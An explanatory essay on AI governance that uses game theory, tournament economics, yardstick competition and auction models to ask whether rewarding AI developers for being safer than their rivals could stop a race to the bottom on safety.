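# Could ranking AI developers by safety stop a race to the bottom?

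## The race between AI developers and the idea of rewarding relative safety

Rewarding relative safety is an AI governance proposal to give developers of advanced AI money, prestige or privileges for being safer than their rivals. These developers build the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They compete for customers, investors and staff, and several are trying to be the first to build systems that surpass human abilities in all areas. They also spend money and time on safety, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, and working out how to keep a very capable system under human control. Supporters of the proposal fear that competition reduces this spending, and hope that the right reward could make developers compete on safety as well.

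Speed and safety draw on the same resources. An engineer who spends a month testing a finished model for weaknesses can't spend that month building the next one, and a model earns nothing while it waits for tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, warns that a developer that delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. It adds that a developer would have reason to underspend on safety even without rivals, because much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders, such as the victims of fake intimate images.

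A race to the bottom is a competition in which each developer cuts safety to keep up with or overtake the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this usually happens. A company reduces its safety testing to release sooner, which puts pressure on the others to do the same. They all end up investing less in safety than they would like, and their relative positions hardly change.

Some writers doubt that competition makes AI less safe. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment (making a model behave as its makers intend). Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which several companies build products on another company's language model. Competition among the product makers generally leads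 them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, though the company that provides the model may still spend too little. These incentives do counter a race to the bottom, but they probably work best on faults that customers can see. A company loses business if its chatbot insults people, but if it skimps on tests for a rare catastrophe, it may lose no business until the catastrophe happens.

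### A game with two developers

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the standard model of the race. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to stay safe or cut corners. Each number below combines everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and its own survival, into one score. Only the order of the numbers matters for the argument.

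| | B stays safe | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays safe** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

In the table, if B stays safe, A gets 3 by staying safe and 5 by cutting corners, a gain of 2. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by staying safe and 2 by cutting corners, a gain of 1. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both cut corners and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed safe.

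A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Both developers cutting corners is an equilibrium, because one that returned to safety by itself would fall from 2 to 1. Both staying safe is not an equilibrium, because either could move from 3 to 5 by cutting corners. If only one cuts corners, that isn't an equilibrium either, because the safe developer can move from 1 to 2 by doing the same. The game therefore has a single equilibrium, and it leaves both developers worse off than if both had stayed safe. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

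Payoffs can fall in this order without unusual assumptions. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a post in a series on modelling AI governance, derives a similar table from the risk of disaster. If two developers both act safely, each earns 1. A risky step triples a developer's own payoff but adds an independent one-in-two chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A developer that takes the step alone can expect 1.5, half of 3, while its careful rival's expected payoff drops to 0.5. If both take it, they escape disaster only one time in four, and each expects 0.75. Each developer again does better by taking the risk, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had acted safely. The post attributes this to safety being a public good in the model, since everyone benefits equally from one developer's caution while only that developer gives up the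 larger payoff that risk could bring.

Not everyone agrees that the real race has this structure. In the table above, a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival gets 5. If it got 2.5 instead, perhaps because it fears the disaster it might cause, it would prefer to stay safe and get 3. It would still cut corners against a rival that does the same, since 2 beats 1. The game would then have two equilibria, one where both developers stay safe and one where both cut corners, and which one they reach would depend on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

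*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a stag hunt for anyone who takes the danger seriously enough. Suppose winning is worth W, losing control of the AI does harm D, and the winner has probability p of losing control. If nobody builds, everyone gets zero. Building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

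The argument is sound, but it concerns only whether to build at all. A developer that skips three weeks of testing adds much less risk, on top of what its rivals already create, so fear of disaster has to be much stronger to deter it. Whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma still matters for rankings. In a stag hunt, a credible ranking might help even without a financial reward, by assuring each developer that the others are holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, that assurance is useless or worse, because a developer gains the most from cutting safety work when it is sure its rival is being cautious.

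Economists have built much fuller models of the race, a line of work that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces back to Armstrong and colleagues in 2016. In an experiment with human participants, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people often chose the unsafe option even where it carried the highest private risk, and that those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. This result is suggestive at most, because the participants were recruits playing a stylised game, while a company has lawyers, a board and a reputation to protect.

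### Absolute and relative rewards

One way out of the dilemma is to change the payoffs. An outside party, such as a government or a donor, could reward developers that stay safe or penalize those that do not.

An absolute reward goes to every developer that reaches a fixed level of safety. A relative reward is money, prestige or privilege that depends on being safer than rivals, whatever level anyone reaches. Suppose a safety test is marked out of 100, with a pass mark of 60. If developer A scores 70 and developer B scores 65, both get an absolute reward but only A gets a relative one. The relative reward gives B a reason to aim for 71, which the pass mark does not, and this incentive to improve never runs out. But a relative reward doesn't guarantee that the winner is safe. If A scores 40 and B scores 30, neither gets the absolute reward, but A still gets the relative one.

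*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarises a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, favours an absolute standard of safety. It supports subsidies for developers whose audited spending plans will meet a set threshold, or penalties for those that miss it, and distinguishes this from subsidising whichever developer seems safest. A developer chosen for its good record might become less careful once it had the money, and one passed over might become reckless. Paying developers at the end of each year for their conduct that year would solve much of the first problem but not the second.

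### What to rank, who judges and what a rank brings

Proposals for relative rewards form a family, and its members differ in three respects that a designer can combine almost at will.

A safety ranking can cover a developer's practices, its models or its plans. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) ranked practices. Working alone and without funding, he listed actions that leading developers should take for safety and scored several developers against the list. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by the strength of their safeguards. FAR.AI's testers worked out what an attacker would have to spend to get a model's reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, and the price was alarmingly low for two of the four models they tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covered plans,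 using 65 criteria to score each of the policies that twelve developers had published for handling catastrophic risks. The choice of what to rank matters because developers will put their effort into whatever the ranking covers, and a company can write an admirable plan and still release a model with weak safeguards.

The judge may be a panel of experts, the public, a set of tests or a regulator. Experts can weigh evidence that no test captures, and they grade the companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. A public vote could work by showing people two unnamed models' answers to the same harmful request and asking which handled it better, though voters would see only the answers, not how the developers run their businesses. Tests are repeatable, and *Race to the Top*, an essay in favour of safety benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare their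 systems), suggested they could give researchers professional reasons to work on safety. Unlike the others, a regulator can enforce its decisions. In the scheme proposed in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024), developers submit their models to a regulator, which enforces a threshold and gives an extra reward to models that comply better than their peers.

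The cheapest reward for a good safety rank is prestige. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said the purpose of its first index was "to provide incentives for companies to improve". *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* says he hoped executives would treat the grades as universities treat the U.S. News rankings, which they dislike but still strive to climb. A donor could add a grant for the safest developer. A government could favour that developer for contracts, or examine its next model sooner where the law requires approval before release. Faster approval is a fitting reward because it gives developers back time they lose by being cautious.

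The last option is to fine the developer ranked last. With two developers, a prize for first place and a fine for last place both encourage each developer to rank above the other. With ten, they affect different companies, because the prize matters most to the two or three with a chance of winning it and the fine matters most to the two or three at risk of paying it.

The best-known version, in which experts vote and the winner receives a grant, has no clear first author, and its parts were proposed separately. Stein-Perlman said in a later comment that a better scorecard than his own would have the backing of a credible organisation and recognised experts to do the scoring, ideally by a set process, but he attached no reward to it. *NAIRA an exercise in regulatory competitive safety*, written at a weekend hackathon, comes closer. It proposes a United States agency that would rank models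 by safety and make developers display the score on the product. A new model would need a two-thirds vote in one committee and then the approval of another, in which the leading developers would hold 40 per cent of the votes, government-appointed inspectors and experts another 40, and smaller developers and public-interest groups 10 each.

Rivals could question the model through encrypted channels before voting. Because a refusal would keep a competitor off the market, they would have a strong incentive to find the model's faults, or to invent some. The proposal presents the resulting inefficiency as an advantage because it would slow sudden jumps in capability. The proposal also includes grants, but these would fund alignment research rather than reward the top-ranked developer.

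### Prizes for safety research

Rewards for rank are easy to confuse with prizes for safety research, which are older and more common. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition awarded $250,000 to eight new benchmarks out of nearly a hundred entries, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. *Proposal for an AI safety prize* suggests that companies pay outsiders for safety ideas the companies use. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, discusses prizes of up to billions of dollars for solving alignment, and suggests limiting some prizes to researchers outside the leading companies, because cash is more likely to motivate those researchers.

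None of these payments depends on how a developer compares with its rivals. A prize won by a university laboratory doesn't change any of the numbers in the table for the two-developer game, and a company could win one for an excellent paper while cutting corners on its next release. Such prizes may help by reducing what a developer gives up to stay safe, but their success would not be evidence that ranking developers works. Some of the practical lessons also apply to ranking. OscarD warns that badly chosen winning conditions encourage people to meet them literally while missing their purpose, and that a panel of experts, the obvious alternative, may reward entrants who look good to the panel.

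### Three positions

There are three main positions on rewarding relative safety. Supporters hold that if the reward for being the safer developer is large enough, cutting corners is no longer the best response to rivals, and the equilibrium shifts. Critics reply that the rewards on offer are very small compared with the value of winning the race, or that they may do harm. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* describes a model in which raising costs for the more safety-conscious developer led to a safer outcome than raising them for its rival, so favouring the more careful developer does not always improve safety. Others want a minimum standard, a fixed level of safety that every developer must meet whatever its rivals do. Tegmark, whose institute publishes the best-known ranking, told Fortune (2025) that competition overrides safety because regulation is lacking. A minimum standard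 can replace a ranking or be combined with one, and FAR.AI publishes a minimal standard for safeguards alongside its leaderboard.

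## How a reward for being safer than rivals could change the equilibrium

In the two-developer game, each developer cuts corners because doing so gives it a higher payoff whatever its rival does. A reward for being safer than the rival could reverse this incentive. Suppose a sponsor with power over both developers, such as a government, promises to take an amount R from the less safe developer and give it to the safer one. If the two are equally safe, the sponsor transfers nothing.

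| | B stays safe | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays safe** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1 + R, B gets 5 − R |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 5 − R, B gets 1 + R | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B stays safe, A gets 3 by staying safe and 5 − R by cutting corners, so A does better by staying safe when R exceeds 2. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 + R by staying safe and 2 by cutting corners too, so A does better by staying safe when R exceeds 1. When R is above 2, staying safe is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to B, so the only equilibrium is for both to stay safe.

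If R = 3, a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival gets 2, instead of the 5 it would get without the scheme. So both stay safe, they tie, and each gets 3. The sponsor never has to transfer any money as long as the developers believe that it would.

A smaller reward may achieve much less. At R = 1.5, a developer whose rival cuts corners prefers safety (2.5 against 2), but a developer whose rival is safe prefers to cut corners (3.5 against 3). In equilibrium, one stays safe and the other cuts corners. If R is below 1, both still cut corners. These thresholds are the two gains from cutting corners in the original game. In a real race, R would have to exceed the larger of that race's two gains for both developers to stay safe.

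The developers could set up this reward themselves. Each would deposit R with a trustee, who would return both deposits after a tie and otherwise hand both to the safer developer. Each has a reason to sign if the other does, because the agreement raises its payoff from 2 to 3. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* similarly suggests that developers may welcome penalties for failing a safety audit, because such penalties make cutting corners less attractive for everyone.

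### Prizes, fines and ties

The scheme works because it combines a prize with a fine. A donor cannot fine anyone, so it can only offer a prize, P.

Suppose the developers split the prize when they tie. Two safe developers then get 3 + P/2 each. If one of them cuts corners, it loses its half of the prize and gets 5, so staying safe is better only when P exceeds 4. (Against a careless rival, a developer gets 1 + P by staying safe and 2 + P/2 by cutting corners, so safety is better when P exceeds 2.) The prize must therefore be twice as large as R had to be. It also costs money every time both developers are safe, because they share it.

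Paying only a developer that is strictly safer than its rival would save a donor that money, but it would not lead both developers to choose safety. A developer with a safe rival gets 3 by matching it and 5 by cutting corners, whatever the size of the prize, P. If the rival cuts corners, safety brings 1 + P instead of 2, so it is the better choice once P exceeds 1. In the resulting equilibrium, one developer is safe and the other cuts corners. Even if P is 10, so that the safe developer gets 11 and the other gets 5, the other has no reason to become safe, because it would only tie and drop to 3.

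A fine without a prize has a different weakness, because both developers may still end up cutting corners. If the less safe developer pays a fine F and ties are not fined, an F above 2 makes safety the best reply to a safe rival. But a developer whose rival cuts corners still prefers to do the same, because its payoff is then 2 instead of 1. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by matching the other.

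| Scheme | Both safe | A safe, B cuts corners | Both cut corners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 2, 2 | Both cut corners |
| Less safe developer pays R to the safer | 3, 3 | 1 + R, 5 − R | 2, 2 | Both safe if R > 2 |
| Prize, split on a tie | 3 + P/2 each | 1 + P, 5 | 2 + P/2 each | Both safe if P > 4 |
| Prize for a strictly safer developer only | 3, 3 | 1 + P, 5 | 2, 2 | One safe, one fast if P > 1 |
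| Fine for a strictly less safe developer only | 3, 3 | 1, 5 − F | 2, 2 | Both safe or both careless if F > 2 |

(A's payoff comes first in each pair.)

The fine keeps a developer from exploiting a safe rival, and the prize gives it a reason to be safe when its rival isn't. A sponsor that can use both needs a fine above 2 and a prize just above 1. Prestige probably works more like this combination than like a cash prize alone, because praising the top company in a ranking usually embarrasses the bottom one.

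*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a study of an idealised AI race, concludes that rewards are a safer choice than punishment when the risk of a technology is unclear at the outset, because punishment could suppress useful and fairly harmless innovation. Where the risk is high enough, punishment may be more effective.

### What economists learned from promotions

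Economists worked out the theory of such rewards decades ago to explain how companies pay their staff. A tournament is a contest that pays by rank rather than absolute output. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked when it makes sense to pay workers this way.

In their model, two workers each decide how much to invest in their skills. A worker's output is that investment plus luck, and the employer can't tell the two apart. Whoever produces more receives a prize W₁ and the other receives a smaller prize W₂, however narrow the margin. Investing more is costly but improves the chance of winning, so each worker stops at the point where the next unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. For two equally able workers, this gives

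C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Here μ is the worker's investment, C′(μ) is the cost of one more unit, and g(0) is how much that unit raises the chance of winning when both workers have invested equally. If winning pays $1 million more than losing, and an extra unit of investment raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, a worker will keep investing until the next unit costs $50,000.

In the formula, effort depends only on the gap between the prizes. Prizes of $3 million and $2 million produce the same effort as prizes of $1 million and nothing, although the larger prizes would persuade more people to enter. This explains why P had to be twice R in the two-developer game. When R is 2, the winner gains 2 and the loser loses 2, so the gap between them is 4, the same as with a prize of 4.

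Two equally able workers invest equally in equilibrium, so luck decides which of them wins, but the prospect of the prize makes both of them work. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have barely changed that day. A prize could affect AI developers similarly. If judges may not declare a tie, R will pass between two equally safe developers more or less at random, but each can still expect 3 on average and neither gains by cutting corners on safety.

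Lazear and Rosen also note that their equilibrium exists only if chance matters enough. If contestants could choose among many levels of effort and the judge could detect the tiniest difference, each would want to edge just ahead of the other until one was better off giving up. The other could then relax, which would tempt the first to try again. A little imprecision in a safety ranking may therefore do no harm, though too much would destroy the incentive.

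Lazear and Rosen found that, for workers who don't mind risk, a well-designed tournament leads to the same efficient investment as paying each worker for output. A bonus for beating a fixed standard does too, if the employer sets the bonus correctly, so their theory gives no general reason to prefer rank to a standard. The better choice can depend on how much the judge is able to find out.

### Comparing and measuring

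Ranking things is often easier than measuring them. A company can pay a salesman a commission on what he sells, but it can't easily calculate how much profit each candidate for chief executive would bring, so it compares the candidates' records and promotes one. Lazear and Rosen expect tournaments in jobs like chief executive, where judging rank costs less than measuring output.

AI safety looks much more like the executive's job than the salesman's, because it is easier to rank developers than to measure how safe each one is. Two experts may disagree about whether a model has a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. They could still agree that a developer that tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons is safer than an otherwise similar one that doesn't.

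This depends heavily on the developers being "otherwise similar". Ranking them is easy when one is better at nearly everything, but it may be no easier than measuring their safety when they have different strengths. If A protects its models better against theft and B has better safeguards against misuse, judges can't rank the two without deciding how much each kind of protection is worth, which again requires measurement.

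A comparison also cancels errors that affect everyone equally. In the earlier example of a safety test with a pass mark of 60, A scored 70 and B scored 65. Suppose the test is harder than its designers intended, which lowers every score by 15 points. A now has 55 and B has 50, so both fail although neither has become less safe, but A still ranks first. An unusually strict examiner would have the same effect, and so would a new method of attack that worked equally well on all models.

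Lazear and Rosen show when this advantage is large enough to matter. The noise in a contestant's result, measured by its variance, is the sum of a part due to individual luck, v, and a part common to all contestants, c. Pay based on measured output is subject to both, for a total of v + c. Comparing the contestant with a rival removes c but adds the rival's luck, for a total of 2v, so the comparison is less noisy only if c is larger than v. If v is 9 and c is 16, the variance is 18 for the comparison and 25 for the direct measurement. If c is only 4, the variance of the direct measurement falls to 13, and the comparison is worse.

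The strength of the argument for comparing AI developers probably depends on the evidence. When testers put the same questions to every model, a badly designed test affects all the scores. The argument is weaker when judges rely on what each company chooses to publish, because some companies disclose far more than others, so most of the error is likely to be specific to the company.

Ranking developers against each other can also be dangerous because it ignores changes that affect all of them equally. This seems fair when two workers both do badly in a recession, since neither is at fault. But if every AI model scores worse on a safety test than its predecessor did, all the models may have become more dangerous, and the ranking would not show it. If judges published scores as well as ranks, readers could at least see the decline.

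### Yardstick competition and a rising target

A regulator can learn from rival companies as well as have them compete. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) addressed a problem with regulating local monopolies such as water companies. If the regulator sets a company's price to cover its costs, the company has little reason to reduce them, because any saving lowers its price. The regulator also doesn't know how low the costs could go. Shleifer proposed basing each company's price on the costs of similar companies elsewhere.

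Consider three identical water companies that each spend £10 to supply a unit of water. Each may charge the average cost of the other two, which is £10. If one of them gets its cost down to £8, it can still charge £10 and keeps the £2. The other two may now charge only £9, the average of £8 and £10, so they lose £1 on each unit until they improve. Once all three have reached £8, the price is £8 everywhere and customers get the whole benefit. The regulator has brought the price down without ever working out what an efficient company would spend. (In the full version, it also pays each company the average of what the others spent on becoming more efficient.)

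A company's yardstick should exclude its own costs. Harada and Yamauchi (2014), in *Yardstick Competition and Franchise Bidding*, examined the Japanese practice of setting a company's price using the average cost of all the companies, including that company. With two companies, each loses half of anything it saves, because its saving lowers the average used to set its price. Making an effort to cut costs is then its dominant choice only if the effort costs no more than half the saving. Under Shleifer's rule, which leaves out the company's own costs, the effort can cost as much as the whole saving. A sponsor that compared AI developers with an industry average should likewise leave each developer out of its own average, especially because there are so few developers.

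Yardstick competition also differs from a tournament because the payment depends on the margin. A sponsor could pay a developer for every point by which its safety score exceeded the average of its rivals. A tiny difference between two developers would then no longer decide who got a large sum, but the judges would need scores they could trust as well as a ranking.

Both methods produce a target that rises as practice improves. If B raises its safety score from 65 to 75, A has to pass 75 to regain first place, even if nobody imagined a score that high when the scheme began. An official writing a fixed standard has to guess what will be possible, then revise the standard if the guess was too low. One developer's success is also good evidence of what the others could do. A company will find it harder to claim that it has no time for a certain test before release if a rival of the same size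 runs that test every time.

Frequently revising a fixed standard can also backfire, because a company that expects a good result this year to bring a tougher target next year has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A yardstick largely avoids it, because each company's target depends on what the others do. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche, in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, found that when a regulator can compare firms, long-term contracts work just as well even if it can't promise not to renegotiate them. Short-term contracts did worse when the regulator was limited in how much it could make a firm pay. If this carries over to AI, a safety reward with rules fixed for several years should work better than a prize whose donor decides each year whether to renew it.

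But the score needed to come first can fall as well as rise. If B's score drops from 65 to 40, A can let its own fall to 41 and still come first. Scores will keep rising only if some developer keeps challenging the leader.

The analogy with water companies is also imperfect because they serve separate areas, while AI developers compete for the same customers. And yardstick competition can discourage improvements that also help other companies, because a company that makes them tightens its own target. This could be a problem for safety research, since a good technique is often easy to copy once its inventor publishes it.

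### What the argument requires

The first requirement is a reward big enough to outweigh what a developer gains by cutting corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives some idea of how strong that incentive could be, using a model in which three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. At the assumed speed of the race, a developer would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that rivals bear part of the danger account for only 0.0075 of this, and the rest comes from competition for commercial leadership. The figure for competition is fitted to the assumed speed rather than observed, so the exact ratio means little, but a reward that leaves that competition unchanged would have a lot to offset.

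Developers may also be slow to respond to the reward, whereas the calculation with R assumes that they switch to safety as soon as it benefits them more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants were more likely to keep choosing the unsafe option after both players had chosen it. A reward only slightly above the threshold might not be enough to end such a pattern.

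The ranking must also reflect how safe developers actually are. Mistakes by the judges reduce the reward a careful developer can expect, and a random ranking gives it no reason to be careful. Even accurate judges could be grading the wrong thing. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speeding up. The paper's model starts from a deliberately pessimistic 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Making every developer devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers this to 53.6 per cent, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1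 per cent. A ranking that gave credit for audits and safety teams but ignored how fast developers were moving could leave much of the danger in place.

For the reward to work, few important developers can remain outside the scheme. Suppose a third developer, beyond the sponsor's reach, cuts corners and starts to win customers from A and B. If this raises A's gain from cutting corners while B stays safe from 2 to 3, then R must exceed 3 to keep A from cutting corners. Even if A and B behave perfectly, the outsider's own risks remain. Restraint by some developers also doesn't reliably spread to the rest. In the same model, when one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way.

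The developers must also be reasonably well matched. In a tournament, extra effort matters most when the contestants are close, so a developer far ahead on safety can relax and one far behind may stop trying. Lazear and Rosen show that handicaps can solve this in a workplace where everyone knows the workers' abilities. Shleifer's method can also adjust for differences between firms that the regulator can observe. But with AI safety, a handicap might give the reward to the more dangerous developer because it had improved more. That could be a sensible way to encourage laggards, but the public might mistake the winner for the safest company.

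Finally, the developers must not collude. Lazear and Rosen assume that they don't, and Harada and Yamauchi count collusion among the main weaknesses of yardstick competition. In the two-developer game, the developers would gain nothing by agreeing to cut corners together, because each would get 2 instead of 3. But they would be tempted to collude if a sponsor wanted more safety than they would choose even without competition. They could then all agree to do only the minimum, which would save them money and produce a tie, with no safer developer to reward.

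## Formal models that pay or punish AI developers for safety

The two-developer game leaves out much of what a sponsor would have to decide, such as how to test the models, how much to pay, and how to make sure the inspectors do their job. Researchers have built fuller models that address these questions. The auction designed by Bornstein and colleagues rewards developers both for reaching a fixed level of safety and for their rank. The race models of The Anh Han and his collaborators, and a later model of private regulators, reward developers for meeting a fixed standard or punish them for missing it.

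### An auction for approval

A pass mark gives developers no reason to exceed it, so a developer that only wants to sell its model spends just enough to pass, or stays out of the market if passing costs more than the model is worth to it. Bornstein and colleagues add a contest among the developers that pass, and call the mechanism CIRCA (Compliance-Incentivized Regulatory-Centered Auction).

The regulator first announces the pass mark and a premium, which could be a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model safe and then submits it. The regulator bars every model that fails and pairs the others at random. The developer of the safer model in each pair gets the premium, but both developers may sell their models.

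This is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid, whether it wins or loses. The bid is the money a developer spends on safety, which it can't recover if its model fails or loses.

The prize has two parts, permission to sell the model and a premium. Each developer places a total value V, between 0 and 1, on the two together. A fraction λ of V, at most one half, comes from the premium, and the rest comes from being allowed to sell. A developer with V = 0.8 and λ = 0.25 therefore values selling at 0.6 and the premium at 0.2. Each developer knows its own values but only the distribution of its rivals' values.

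Let p be the cost of just reaching the pass mark and v the value a developer places on the premium. Let F(v) be the share of participating developers that value the premium at less than v. In equilibrium, developers that value the premium more also spend more, so F(v) is the developer's chance of beating a random rival. Its best bid is

b = p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

The term v × F(v) is the developer's expected winnings from the contest. The developer keeps part of this, equal to the integral, as profit and spends the rest on extra safety.

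The formula becomes simpler if all values of V and λ are equally likely. For a premium worth no more than p/2, the bid is then

b = p + v² × ln(p) / (p − 1)

Suppose that p = 0.5 and v = 0.2. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, and dividing it by −0.5 gives 1.386. Multiplying this by v², or 0.04, gives 0.055, which the developer adds to p to get its bid of 0.555. It has a 55 per cent chance of winning a premium worth 0.2, so it expects to win 0.11 on average, and it spends half of that on safety beyond the pass mark.

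Bornstein and colleagues imagine that Google expects to earn $3 billion from a new model. If the 0.6 in this example represents that $3 billion, passing costs $2.5 billion and the premium is worth $1 billion. The contest then raises Google's spending on safety by about $277 million. The extra spending can never exceed the value of the premium, so a $10,000 tax credit, which the paper also uses as an example, would add at most $10,000.

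The premium also attracts developers that would otherwise stay out. A developer that values selling at 0.48 won't pay 0.5 to pass, but it will if it also has a good chance of a premium worth 0.32.

Compliance reportedly rises by about 20 per cent and participation by about 15 per cent, compared with a regulator that enforces the same pass mark but pays no premium. Both figures come from calculations with invented values for the developers. The 20 per cent is an increase in spending, not in measured safety, and it depends on the pass mark. When p is 0.5 and all values are equally likely, the formula gives an average bid of about 0.56, 12 per cent above the cost of passing. The gain in participation nearly vanishes when passing is very cheap or very expensive.

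The comparison favors the auction, because only the auction offers developers extra money. A regulator could instead divide the same budget equally among all models that pass, which would also attract more developers. It could then raise the pass mark to get more safety from each of them. Bornstein and colleagues don't compare their auction with this alternative, so their results don't show that paying for rank is the best use of the money.

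### What the auction takes for granted

CIRCA requires a single safety score for each AI model. Bornstein and colleagues suggest that a regulator could combine several measures into one score, and cite the Future of Life Institute's index as an existing example. But if user privacy and preparedness for extreme risks both count, a developer can win the premium by improving whichever is cheaper, even if the other matters more. CIRCA also assumes that developers and the regulator test on the same kind of data, so each developer knows its score in advance and luck doesn't affect who wins a pairing.

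Another assumption is that more spending always increases safety, and that a given level of safety costs every developer the same. The paper supports the first half with an experiment on image classifiers that guess a person's gender from a photograph. As the share of training photographs from an under-represented racial group rose from 5 to 50 per cent, a measure of unfairness between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This is reasonable evidence about fairness in a small classifier but weak evidence about catastrophic risks, because a company can spend heavily on a method of control that turns out not to work.

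The regulator must also be able to keep unsafe models off the market. In the example above, the developer spends 0.555, and about nine-tenths of that (0.5) goes on reaching the pass mark so that its model isn't barred. A donor who offered the same premium without the power to bar models would induce spending of only about 0.06, because there would be no pass mark to reach. Even a regulator with this power would miss a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally.

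CIRCA's most important omission is the race between developers. The value of selling a model doesn't depend on what rivals do, so a developer that spends an extra three months on safety loses no customers to a faster one. The auction shows how a premium can raise safety above a minimum, but not whether it would stop a race to the bottom.

The random pairing is easier to fix. The second-safest developer might be paired with the safest and get nothing, while a much less safe one wins its own pairing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times and paying each developer in proportion to its wins. The regulator could also pay by position in the ranking, so the developer in the middle gets half the premium.

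### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race between two developers to complete a fixed number of rounds of work. In each round, they choose to play SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE costs money and moves a developer forward by one step. Playing UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward by s steps, where s is greater than 1. If s is 1.5, a developer that always plays UNSAFE finishes a 90-round race in the time a developer that always plays SAFE takes to complete 60 rounds.

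In each round, the developers divide the income from their existing products in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, and developers who tie share it. Playing UNSAFE carries two risks. The first is a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned, which has probability p_r if it never plays SAFE and half that if it plays UNSAFE half the time. The second is that outsiders may discover the unsafe work in any round, and the developer then earns nothing from its products in that round.

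The model uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever is doing well. It doesn't assume that developers calculate their best move. In a simulated population of 100 developers, each compares its results with another's and tends to copy the more successful one, while a few try something new at random. The predicted behaviour is the one the population settles into most of the time.

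If the final prize is large and close, the income from each round hardly matters. Suppose the prize is worth 100, s is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time that safe developers need, so the prize is worth 150 per unit of time. With only a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, the unsafe developer can expect 60, and its rival gets nothing. Two unsafe developers can expect 30 each.

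| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma.

When the risk is 90 per cent, an unsafe developer expects only 15 against a safe rival, so developers learn to be safe without any regulator. At 20 per cent, two unsafe developers expect 60 each, more than if both were safe. In general, developers do better as a group by being safe when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, but they learn to be safe only when it is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, and argue that regulation to enforce safety is useful only there. The zone grows when more than two developers compete, because at least one of them is more likely to act unsafely and win.

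If the prize is far away, income from each round and the chance that unsafe work is discovered both matter more. Suppose a round's income is 4, safety costs 1, and only one of the two developers is safe. If unsafe work can't be discovered, the unsafe developer earns 2.4 in a round and the safe one 0.6. If there is a 50% chance of discovery, the unsafe developer can expect 1.2 and the safe one 1.8. In a long race where the risk is low, heavy monitoring can make developers more cautious than is in their own interest.

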